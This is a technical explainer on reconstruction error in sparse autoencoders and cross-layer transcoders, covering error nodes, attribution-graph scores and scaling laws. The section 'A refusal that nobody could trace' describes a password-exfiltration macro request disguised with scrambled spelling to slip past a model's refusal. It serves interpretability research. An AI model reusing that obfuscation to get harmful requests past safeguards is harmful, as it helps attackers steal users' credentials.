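An SAE's encoder computes all its feature activations in one step, and it may select a poor set of features. Engels and colleagues kept the learned feature directions but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that repeatedly adds the feature that most reduces the remaining error. They let it use as many active features on each token as the original SAE had used. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so the encoder's selection of features is probably not the main cause of that error. However, gradient pursuit adds features one at a time, so it may miss a better combination.

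Their other attempt used information from earlier in the model. The layer-19 residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs added to it each have an SAE. A linear function of these SAEs' outputs predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error, depending on which output they used, and 6 to 10% of the total error. Some of what one SAE misses is therefore available in another's features, which could help when tracing circuits.

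The layer-20 SAE's own output predicted 50% of its nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this number is misleading, because they calculate the nonlinear error by subtracting that output from the activation.

### A model of the error, and its assumptions

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part, which no small set of directions can represent. If the SAE learns only the most common features, and learns those imperfectly, then

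error = features not learned + dense part + introduced error

The introduced error is the difference between what the learned features contribute to the activation and the SAE's estimate of that contribution. A feature with a slightly wrong direction, or one active at the wrong strength, would produce it. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error consists mostly of the first two terms and the nonlinear error mostly of the third.

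This is a hypothesis, and it assumes that a linear function of the activation cannot predict the introduced error, although shrinkage is an obvious exception. It also assumes that a linear function can pick out the missing features, which becomes difficult when many features share a few dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that if two sparse features share one dimension, every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Missing features in superposition would therefore contribute to the nonlinear error too. Engels and colleagues recognise this and treat the nonlinear error as an upper limit on the introduced error.

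They tested the method using an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations, so the true features were known. To imitate the three terms, they hid some features, added random noise to the activations, and added separate noise to the new reconstructions. The estimates of the dense part and the introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the corresponding noise. But when they built the activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. The method therefore depends on how the features are arranged, which nobody knows for the missing ones.

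Independent evidence for the first term comes from *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. A dictionary that covers one subject has more room for that subject's rarer features, so if missing features make up much of the linear error, specialising should reduce the linear error most. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a linear function could predict less of it. This supports the idea that general dictionaries lack features they could in principle have learned, but it doesn't identify what the remaining error contains.

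### Comparing the error with random noise

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested how SAE errors affect the predictions of GPT-2 small, and called the errors "pathological". He replaced activations either with their SAE reconstructions or with random vectors at the same distance from the original. The two replacements should have had similar effects if the SAE's error were harmless noise. Over 2 million tokens, reconstructions in the residual stream changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs on attention outputs, the factor was only 0.9 to 1.7.

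Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Errors building up over many tokens did not explain it either, because the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as a random vector when Gurnee replaced a single token's activation. The gap varied a lot. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random vector, while others did far more, and he found no relationship between the size of the gap and how common the token was.

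Gurnee mentioned a weakness in this comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random vector of this kind is equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose a model with 1,000 dimensions is sensitive to only 100 of them. On average, a random vector will have 10% of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. An error made of real features may have nearly all of it there, and so do far more damage than a random error of the same length.

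In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated Gurnee's experiment and confirmed the result for random vectors equally likely to point in any direction. They also tested two more realistic kinds of noise: the difference between two activations taken from other tokens, and the difference between two artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones. Both kinds generally changed predictions by an amount much closer to the change caused by the SAE. At layer 6 the amounts were almost the same, but the match varied from layer to layer, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why.

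An earlier attempt at a better comparison moved each activation towards another activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this exaggerated the effect of the noise, because it also subtracted part of the original activation. Their noise avoids this problem.

The later result removes most of the reason to call the errors pathological, but it does not make them harmless. An SAE error changes the model's predictions about as much as a shift of the same length between ordinary activations. We should expect this if the error contains real features, but it would also fit an error with a dense part that the model uses. The comparison can therefore rule out noise in arbitrary directions, but it does not show which other source is responsible.

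The damage also depends on the SAE's training. Lee and Heimersheim tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions. These SAEs generally had longer errors than ordinary SAEs, but the errors changed the predictions little. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened these errors, the damage stayed low at first and then rose steeply.

### Curved features, dense features and shrinkage

Besides rare features, the common explanations for the remaining error are features that need more than one direction, features that are active on most tokens, and shrinkage. These explanations lead to different predictions about how much error would remain with a larger dictionary.

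| Source of error | Larger dictionary, same number of active features | More active features, same dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features not yet learned | Error falls as the dictionary learns them | Error falls a little, through combinations of other features |
| Curved features | Error falls as more directions cover the curve | Error falls, because neighbouring directions can combine |
| Dense features or noise | Error hardly falls | Error falls |
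| Shrinkage | Error stays about the same | Error falls if a weaker penalty is what allows more features |

The usual example of a curved feature is the days of the week. Researchers have found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions, so an SAE needs several features to describe it. If the points are spread evenly around the circle and the SAE may use only one feature at a time, seven evenly spaced directions give an average squared error of about 6.5% of the point's squared length. Seventy directions reduce this to less than 0.1%. If two features may be active at once, four directions spaced 90 degrees apart can represent every point exactly.

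A large enough dictionary can therefore remove the error caused by curvature alone, as Shi and colleagues also stress, but the error may fall slowly as the dictionary grows. With one active feature per point, using ten times as many directions reduces the squared error about a hundredfold on a curve, about tenfold on a two-dimensional surface, and by only 37% on a ten-dimensional surface.

Researchers are still studying how SAEs represent curved features in practice. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a 2026 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes three outcomes. In "shattering", each feature covers one small piece of the curve. In "compact capture", a few features act as coordinates for the whole curve. In "dilution", a moderate number of features cover overlapping regions. All three occurred in SAEs trained on artificial shapes such as spheres and Möbius strips, depending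 on how many features could be active. SAEs trained on real models showed dilution. For example, one temperature feature was active for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

Shi and colleagues describe related experiments by Usha Bhalla and colleagues with five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. As the researchers used more features to reconstruct a curve, the explained variance kept rising, even when the features far outnumbered the dimensions the curve occupied. An SAE with a limited number of active features would therefore leave some of the curve in the reconstruction error.

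It is less clear that the models use curved features. In GPT-2 small, the activations for days and months form neat circles, but Shi and colleagues report that the model answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly and 10 of 144 about months. They also cite a construction in which compressing twelve related one-dimensional features produces a similar circle. A circle in the activations therefore doesn't prove that the model treats it as a single feature.

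Other features might not fit any sum of directions. In a separate note in the same *Circuits Updates*, Olah distinguishes features that take several dimensions from features that do not behave linearly. The circle can still be linear in his sense if its contribution adds to those of other features and scaling it represents intensity. If features broke these rules, much of the field's mathematics would need rethinking. Engels and colleagues cite an example of nonlinear features in small recurrent networks on an artificial task, but nobody has shown that such features account for much of the error in large language models.

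Dense features create a different problem. Suppose part of the activation is noise spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions. Any 60 fixed directions can capture only 6% of its squared length on average. Choosing the best 60 from a large dictionary captures more, but the gain grows only roughly with the logarithm of the dictionary's size. The error left by such a dense part would therefore stay nearly the same as the dictionary grows, which resembles the floor that Engels and colleagues fitted.

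Gao and colleagues found that their error curves levelled off and suggested unstructured noise as a cause. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which larger dictionaries helped much less on Gaussian noise than on activations from GPT-2 small. The control shows that noise would make error fall slowly as dictionaries grow, but it doesn't show that real activations contain such noise.

However, limiting the number of active features does not always leave dense features in the error. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models and found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. This direction comes from "massive activations", which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens. The SAEs reconstructed the direction almost perfectly, and less than 0.3% of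 the total error lay along it.

The error in all the other directions was much larger than the usual figures suggested. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, then

total FVU = w × FVU along it + (1 − w) × FVU elsewhere

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, SAEs with 64 active features missed 12 to 33% of this remaining variance. The problem also appears in SAEs they did not train themselves. In the published Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the total FVU.

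A dense direction can also take up features that the SAE could have used for something else. The SAEs usually built the dominant direction from dozens of features, rather than one, that each pointed partly along it and whose other components largely cancelled out. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error outside it fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested. They removed only one direction, so a large number of weaker dense features could still matter.

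Shrinkage is the easiest of these explanations to test, because it comes from the penalty and not from the model's activations. Engels and colleagues found that the Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, even though those SAEs use a design that largely avoids shrinkage. But a reconstruction can be shorter for another reason. If the error is perpendicular to it, then

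‖x̂‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖e‖²

and a reconstruction that misses 19% of the squared length will be 10% shorter without any shrinkage. Gradient pursuit provides a better check, because it chooses the feature activations again without any penalty on their size. Since it reduced the total FVU by only 3 to 5%, shrinkage cannot explain most of the error in these SAEs, although it may explain more in older ones trained with an L1 penalty.

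## Error nodes in attribution graphs

Researchers use replacement models mainly to trace circuits, the chains of features that lead to a model's output. An attribution graph diagrams these chains for a single prompt. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and its arrows show how much one node contributes to another. The graph also needs error nodes to represent the part of the MLPs' output that the features do not account for.

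### Building the local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues build the graph from a local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record the input m and output y of every MLP at every token position, along with the attention patterns and normalization factors. Then they replace each MLP's output y with ŷ, its reconstruction by the cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

Next, they freeze the attention weights and the normalization divisor. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of information from different positions. The weights depend on the residual stream in a complicated way, but if they are fixed, the output is a linear function of the stream. Normalization divides the stream by a measure of its size, so it is linear too when the divisor is fixed. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active.

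Finally, they add the error from the original run, e = y − ŷ, to the CLT's output at each layer and position. The error is now a constant, like the attention patterns.

We can check layer by layer that this model matches the original. Both start from the same token vectors. Since the attention patterns are the same, the first MLP's replacement receives the same input m as the MLP did, activates the same features and produces the same ŷ. Adding the error gives

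ŷ + e = ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

which is the original MLP's output. The next layer therefore also receives the same input as in the original run, and the argument repeats until the last layer.

This argument holds for any CLT, however poor. If no feature were ever active and ŷ were always zero, each error would equal the entire MLP output, and the final predictions would still match exactly, even though the model would explain nothing about the MLPs. The exact match only guarantees that the nodes of the graph, including the errors, add up to the original computation.

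The graph has one error node for each MLP layer at each token position. The 18-layer model from the earlier sections has 17 MLPs because its first layer lacks one, so a ten-token prompt gives 170 error nodes. With an average of 88 active features per token, the same graph has about 880 feature nodes. The two counts are hard to compare because a feature node is one direction with one strength, while an error node contains everything the features missed at its layer and position.

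### How the edges work

Edges start at tokens, features and errors, and end at features and possible next tokens. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

w(s → t) = a × (sum over layers ℓ of dℓᵀ Jℓ f)

Here a is the activation of s, dℓ is its decoder direction for layer ℓ, and f is the encoder direction of t. The sum covers the layers from that of s up to the one just before t. The matrix Jℓ describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the source's position at layer ℓ to the target's position and layer, either straight along the residual stream or through attention heads. For an error node, the error vector takes the place of the activation and decoder directions:

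w(e → t) = eᵀ J f

Apart from constants, the weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in their paper on *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, that one backward pass through the frozen model gives all the edges into a target. Earlier gradient-based methods were also fast but only estimated the weights.

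The effect of an error depends on its direction as well as its size, so a small error can have a large influence on the graph even when a larger one has none. In the worked example from the first section, the error is (0, 0.8, −0.6). If the target features are at the same position and J leaves the vector unchanged, this error adds 0.8 to the input of a feature with encoder direction (0, 1, 0) and nothing to the input of a feature with encoder direction (1, 0, 0).

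In the original model, the error depends on the earlier layers, since both y and ŷ depend on m. But the CLT does not explain this dependence, and the local replacement model treats the error as a constant. An error node therefore has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A researcher tracing the output back through the graph has to stop at an error node, without learning what the error represents or what caused it.

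Freezing attention leaves a separate gap in attribution graphs, which show what information attention moved but not why. The research group OpenMOSS has tried to fill this gap by adding interpretable attention to the replacement model, and the online platform Neuronpedia now supports graphs built this way.

### The influence matrix and the two scores

Most influence on the output is indirect, so researchers need to add up the paths that pass through several nodes. Ameisen and colleagues first replace every edge weight by its absolute value and then rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The resulting matrix A has an entry for each pair of nodes, which gives the share of the target's direct input that comes from the source. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along paths of two steps, multiplying again gives three steps, and so on. The total is

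B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops. Each entry of B adds up the strengths of all the paths from one node to another, and the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

A small graph shows how this works. Its output takes 0.7 of its input from feature 2 and 0.3 from an error. Feature 2 takes 0.6 from feature 1 and 0.4 from another error. Feature 1 takes all of its input from a token in the prompt. The influences on the output are:

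| Source | Calculation | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Feature 1 | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Token | 0.7 × 0.6 × 1 | 0.42 |
| Error into feature 2 | 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Error into the output | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Every path, followed backwards, ends at either a token or an error, so the influences of the token and the two errors add up to 1. The replacement score is the share that starts at tokens:

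replacement score = token influence / (token influence + error influence) = 0.42

The completeness score asks how much of each node's direct input comes from something other than an error, and averages the answers with more weight on influential nodes. The output has a weight of 1, and the features have the influences from the table:

completeness score = (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 1) / (1 + 0.7 + 0.42) = 1.54 / 2.12 ≈ 0.73

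If the graph has several possible next tokens, each one's weight is its probability.

This average covers only nodes that receive input. If it also included the token and error nodes, counted as fully explained because no error feeds into them, the same graph would have a completeness of 2.54 / 3.12, or 0.81. Readers therefore need to know which nodes the software includes before comparing completeness scores.

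The scores also depend on how negative edges are treated. Suppose features add 10 to another feature's input and an error subtracts 9, leaving 1. With absolute values, the error accounts for 9/19, or 47%, of the influence. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead. The error's share would then be zero, even though the input would be ten times as large without the error. Absolute values avoid that mistake, but they don't show whether an error supports or suppresses a feature.

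### Why shorter paths raise the replacement score

Suppose every node on a path gets a share q of its input from non-error nodes. After n steps, the replacement score, which is the share of influence that gets back to the tokens, is qⁿ, while the completeness score is q for any path length. With q = 0.8, the replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

In the small graph, a CLT might use one feature in place of the two. If the token supplied all of this feature's input, and the feature still supplied 0.7 of the output's input, the replacement score would rise from 0.42 to 0.70, but completeness would rise only from 0.73 to 0.82.

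Ameisen and colleagues compared the two kinds of transcoder, each with 10 million features in total, on the 18-layer model. One example was a sentence about examiner interviews that the model completes with "telephone".

| Replacement model | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

These scores are for a single prompt. The completeness scores are almost the same, so the CLT's advantage in replacement probably comes mostly from shorter paths. On another prompt, which asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, the average path length was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If the paths on the first prompt had the same lengths, the formula would give replacement scores of 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. These rough estimates are close to the actual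 scores.

On the Copenhagen prompt, one path through the per-layer transcoders has seven steps, all through features for Copenhagen. The extra steps arise because the residual stream grows with depth in many models, so later layers have to strengthen old information to keep it from fading relative to the rest. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each step, whereas a CLT needs only one feature for all of them. If errors supplied 5% of the input at every step, only about 70% of the influence would survive seven steps. A missing feature in the middle of the chain would be worse, because an error node would take its place and the path could not be traced back past it.

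But a CLT can also shorten paths that are not just repetition. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthen each other over several layers, but the CLT graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful if the original model really works this way. A higher replacement score can therefore come from leaving out steps that the original model takes, and only perturbing both models can reveal this.

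The example also shows that graph scores can differ greatly from ordinary measures of reconstruction. The CLT with 10 million features had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, but errors account for 39% of the influence on the output in its graph. This is partly because errors accumulate along paths. It is also because edges are proportional to the length of the error, while the normalized error uses squared length, and 11.5% of the squared length corresponds to 34% of the length.

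Across a larger set of prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change to the method. Adding features also helped a good deal, but with diminishing returns.

### Pruning adds to the unexplained part

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

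When they score the pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. For a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of an invented security group, the results were:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers its completeness score by 0.17. That may be worthwhile for someone who has to read the graph, but a pruned graph's score reflects two kinds of missing material. The researcher can restore the removed features and interpret them, but the part that the CLT failed to reconstruct stays uninterpretable at every pruning threshold.

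The diagrams that most readers see in papers are smaller still, because researchers choose the interesting features by hand and group similar ones together. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't apply either score to these diagrams, because the diagrams often leave out features that are necessary but dull, such as one that marks the prompt as a maths problem.

### A refusal that nobody could trace

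In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asked a model to write an Office macro that finds and exfiltrates passwords, but disguised the request with random capital letters and scrambled spelling. The model refused. The graph showed features related to refusal at the point where the reply began, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal features back to the words that had triggered them.

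Ameisen and colleagues think this may not be surprising, because the prompt was very unlike ordinary text. The result fits the finding in *At the Edge of Understanding* that unfamiliar inputs often have larger reconstruction errors. It also makes attribution graphs less useful for explaining how a model handles disguised requests, since the disguise that might get a request past the model can also make the CLT fail.

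The completeness score might not reveal a failure like this. In a hypothetical graph, the output depends entirely on a refusal feature, which depends entirely on a feature for harmful requests. That feature takes 95% of its input from errors on the disguised words and 5% from the tokens. The completeness score is (1 + 1 + 0.05) / 3, or 0.68, which is close to the 0.70 of the acronym graph at the default setting. The replacement score is 0.05. The graph fully explains two of the three steps but leaves mostly unexplained how the model recognised the request.

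Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence starts at error nodes. A high score doesn't rule this out, because even a small share of influence from error nodes can contain the one mechanism the researcher is looking for.

### Scores from an open-source CLT

Training a CLT used to require software that only a few laboratories had. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open-source library for training CLTs, labelling their features and computing the graphs. They used it to train a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, in about 17 hours on eight H100 processors. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for this model and GPT-2.

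These scores look much better than the 0.61 and 0.80 of the "telephone" graph, but they come from different models and, almost certainly, different prompts. Draye and colleagues don't say which prompts they used for their general figures. The one graph they show, of GPT-2 completing 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. That prompt probably involves fewer steps and more common features than most of Ameisen and colleagues' evaluation prompts, which leave out the easiest tokens.

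The reconstruction errors also make it unlikely that CLT-Forge simply produces better replacements. Its CLT for Llama-3.2-1B explained about 75% of the variance with an average of 23 active features per token, and its CLT for GPT-2 explained 75% with 10. If the two papers normalize the error in similar ways, both CLTs left about twice as much unexplained as the largest CLT for the 18-layer model. Easier prompts or shorter paths could explain why their replacement scores were still higher.

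Draye and colleagues also tried to train a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly. Training became unstable and the results were noisy, so they continued to minimise reconstruction error as a substitute.

### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

Error nodes predate CLTs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They wrote each activation as its SAE reconstruction plus an error, and treated both as parts of the model's computation. The errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance.

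They measured the importance of a node with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let S be the model's preference for a plural verb over a singular one. The effect of a node is then

effect = S(first prompt, with the node's value from the second) − S(first prompt)

If moving a node's value from the plural prompt into the singular one makes the model prefer "are" to "is", the node carries information about number. This measurement also works for error nodes, even though nobody can say what they represent. Rerunning the model for every node would be too slow, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients.

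Their error nodes can also have incoming edges, unlike those in attribution graphs, because the original model's computation is still there and gradients can pass through it. A researcher can therefore trace a path into and out of an error node, but still has no interpretation of that step.

To test a circuit, they replaced every node outside it with its average value over the data, and calculated

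faithfulness = (S_circuit − S_empty) / (S_full − S_empty)

where S_empty is the score with every node averaged, and S_full is the score of the original model. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 0 and the chosen circuit 3, its faithfulness is 0.75.

The published version of the paper (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adds results for Gemma-2-2B. About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, and about 500 accounted for most of Gemma-2-2B's. To account for half of the performance, neuron circuits needed around 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. These tests covered only the last two thirds of each circuit, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words that don't appear in the test prompts.

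The comparison with neurons is not quite fair, since a single error node can contain as much information as a whole activation vector. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and no number of additional features restored its earlier performance. This difference is expected, because everything that later layers read at a position passes through the residual stream.

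The model needed the features as well as the errors to do the task. When Marks and colleagues removed only a few of the circuit's nodes from the otherwise complete model and left all the errors in place, the model could no longer do the task. (They call this test "completeness", but it is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph.)

They also noticed that errors accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, which suggests that this share could be used to measure SAE quality. However, the circuits small enough to study by hand were far from complete. For sentences with a relative clause, such as "The girls that the teacher sees", the circuits for Pythia-70M (86 nodes) and Gemma-2-2B (223 nodes) both had a faithfulness of 0.21.

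### What removing and restoring the errors shows

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, examined this relative-clause task more closely in Gemma-2-2B, using the published Gemma Scope SAEs. They describe their results as preliminary. In a prompt such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to choose a next verb that agrees with "girls", not "assistants". The most influential error nodes were on the last word of the prompt, "hate" in this example.

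Kutsyk and colleagues first found a problem with average faithfulness. When the full model scores the two verb forms almost equally, the denominator of the formula is close to zero, and the result can be enormous. If the full model scores only 0.1 above the empty circuit and the chosen circuit scores 0.5 above it, the faithfulness is 5. They kept only the prompts on which the model was clearly confident, about 16,000 out of 50,000, and the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others. They selected nodes with a different gradient estimate from the one Marks and colleagues used, so the drop doesn't show that the earlier averages were wrong by the same amount.

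Replacing the residual-stream errors on the last word with their averages at every layer except the final two lowered faithfulness to 0.13. Removing the errors from only a few neighbouring early layers had little effect, but removing those from layers 11 to 18 lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. Removing features from a similar range of layers lowered it less, even when those features had a larger total effect by the gradient estimate. These comparisons are uncertain because later layers sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones.

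Next, they removed the errors again but reset some later features to their values in the undamaged model. Restoring about 25 of the most important features per layer in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness from 0.13 to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the version of the experiment. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 made little difference. Faithfulness reached 1.0 only when they restored 100 features per layer and set the errors to zero instead of to their averages, although the post's summary describes the recovery as complete. They found the full recovery with zeros puzzling, because zeros should disturb the model more than averages do.

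The recovery suggests that the errors on this task matter largely because the model needs them to compute features that later SAEs do capture. If so, part of what is missing is the intermediate steps that produce those features, and a researcher could recognise the "plural subject" feature at layer 18 without knowing how the model computed it. Restoring the features does not rule out other routes, since other information in the errors might affect the verb through paths that the experiment did not alter.

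Kutsyk and colleagues favour an explanation called cross-layer superposition, in which the model builds up a feature over several layers. An SAE trained on one layer might miss the unfinished versions and leave them in the error. They could not test this properly because the test required a crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features for several layers together, and their attempts to train one left many features inactive on every input. They also consider simpler explanations, including ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn and older, redundant versions of a mechanism that the model still uses.

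In separate experiments, Hua tested whether information can be read directly from the error by training linear classifiers, known as probes, on statements such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Ukraine". The probes had to detect simple properties, such as whether the statement was true, and combinations of two properties, such as whether exactly one of them held. At first, probes trained on the SAE error did better than probes trained on the complete activation, even though the activation contains the error. With a better training method, accuracy rose everywhere and probes trained on the complete activation did best. The errors contain readable information about these statements, but the model may not use it. When Hua used the probes to push the model towards answering "True", the one trained on the error had a weaker effect.

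A reader of the post objected to the restoration experiment, drawing on the split between linear and nonlinear error from the previous section. If the nonlinear error is mostly distortion that the SAE adds, the error nodes may matter only because they cancel it. Without them, the next MLP would receive an input unlike any in its training and fail to compute its usual features. Restoring those features would then repair damage done by the SAE and provide no evidence about hidden steps in the original model.

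Kutsyk replied that swapping error nodes between prompts also has an effect. Moving the error from a plural prompt into a singular one makes the model more likely to choose the plural verb, so the error must contain information about the particular prompt. The reader agreed that this weakens the objection but thought both explanations could be partly true.

The reply shows that the error contains information about grammatical number, but not that the SAE lacks a feature for it. Suppose an SAE has a good feature for plural subjects but always reconstructs it at 90% of its true strength. The other 10% ends up in the error, so swapping the errors will shift the verb even though no feature is missing. Removing and restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately would help distinguish these cases, but Kutsyk and colleagues did not do this.

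## How far the error can be reduced

Reconstruction error would be a temporary problem if it kept falling towards zero as dictionaries grew. Researchers study this by fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to the errors of dictionaries of different sizes and extending it to sizes nobody has trained.

### Does the error have a floor?

The best-known scaling law comes from Gao and colleagues. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and fitted the error with

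L(n, k) = A(k) / n^α(k) + B(k)

Here n is the number of features in the dictionary, k is the number active on each token, and L is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, B(k), depends only on k, so for a given k, a larger dictionary cannot bring L below B(k).

With 32 active features, the published constants give an α of about 0.16 and a floor of about 0.20:

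| Features in the dictionary | Part that shrinks with size | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 17 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

At 17 million features, roughly the size of the largest SAE in the study, the floor already makes up two thirds of the error. The floor is close to the 18.6% that Shi and colleagues report for a layer of Gemma 2 9B. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 512 lowers the fitted floor only from 20% to 16%.

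The floor is a property of the fitted curve and doesn't prove that larger dictionaries must stop improving. Gao and colleagues included it because the curve fitted much better with it. They had expected no floor, because a large enough dictionary could hold a direction for every possible activation and reproduce each one with a single feature. Such a dictionary would be useless, though, since it would be a list of activations with no structure to interpret.

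"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" suggests that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones are harder to compress. The paper tests the extreme case by training SAEs on random Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small. The error fell in proportion to n^−0.04, where n is the number of features, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 small's real activations. At those rates, halving the error takes 14 times as many features for the real activations and 34 million times as many for the noise. The error from a noisy component could therefore look constant across every SAE size that is practical to train, even if it never quite stopped falling.

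Curvature is another possible cause of the error floor. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Only six layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate a floor. Within each model, the floor was higher at layers whose activations lay on more strongly curved surfaces with more dimensions.

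Because curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real models, Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary the two separately. The number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature better predicted the error left at the largest dictionary size, and the SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

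Zaher and colleagues argue that a few features can span only a flat region, so a curved surface will always leave some error if few enough features are active. This seems too strong, because adding directions along a curve shrinks the error towards zero, as in the earlier circle example. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the error floor would persist in an infinitely large dictionary. Some of the levelling off could also come from training, because the largest Gemma Scope SAEs were trained less for their size than the smaller ones.

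Even if the error has no true floor, the computation needed to reduce it rises quickly. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew as about n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of features in the dictionary. If the computation per token is proportional to n, a dictionary ten times as large takes about 45 times as much computation to train. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their errors fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A developer who kept the dictionary the same size from one model generation to the next would probably see the error grow.

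### Sharing a budget across layers

Researchers can also reduce the error by using a fixed number of active features more efficiently. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from ByteDance, did this for CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. Each CLT had 32,768 features per layer, or about 1.2 million in total.

The simplest way to use TopK in a CLT is to keep the same number of features at every layer, even though some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. With ten features per layer, the FVU was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer.

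Cross-Layer TopK keeps 360 active features per token across the whole model. To choose them, it multiplies each feature's activation by the combined length of its decoder directions, then ranks the features of all layers together by the result and takes the highest. Most layers from 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active features each, while the last layer had fewer than one on average.

Zhuo and colleagues compared this with three other designs. BatchTopK shares its budget among all tokens in a training batch as well as all layers. JumpReLU is the activation function of the original CLTs.

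| Design | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK with a uniform budget | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
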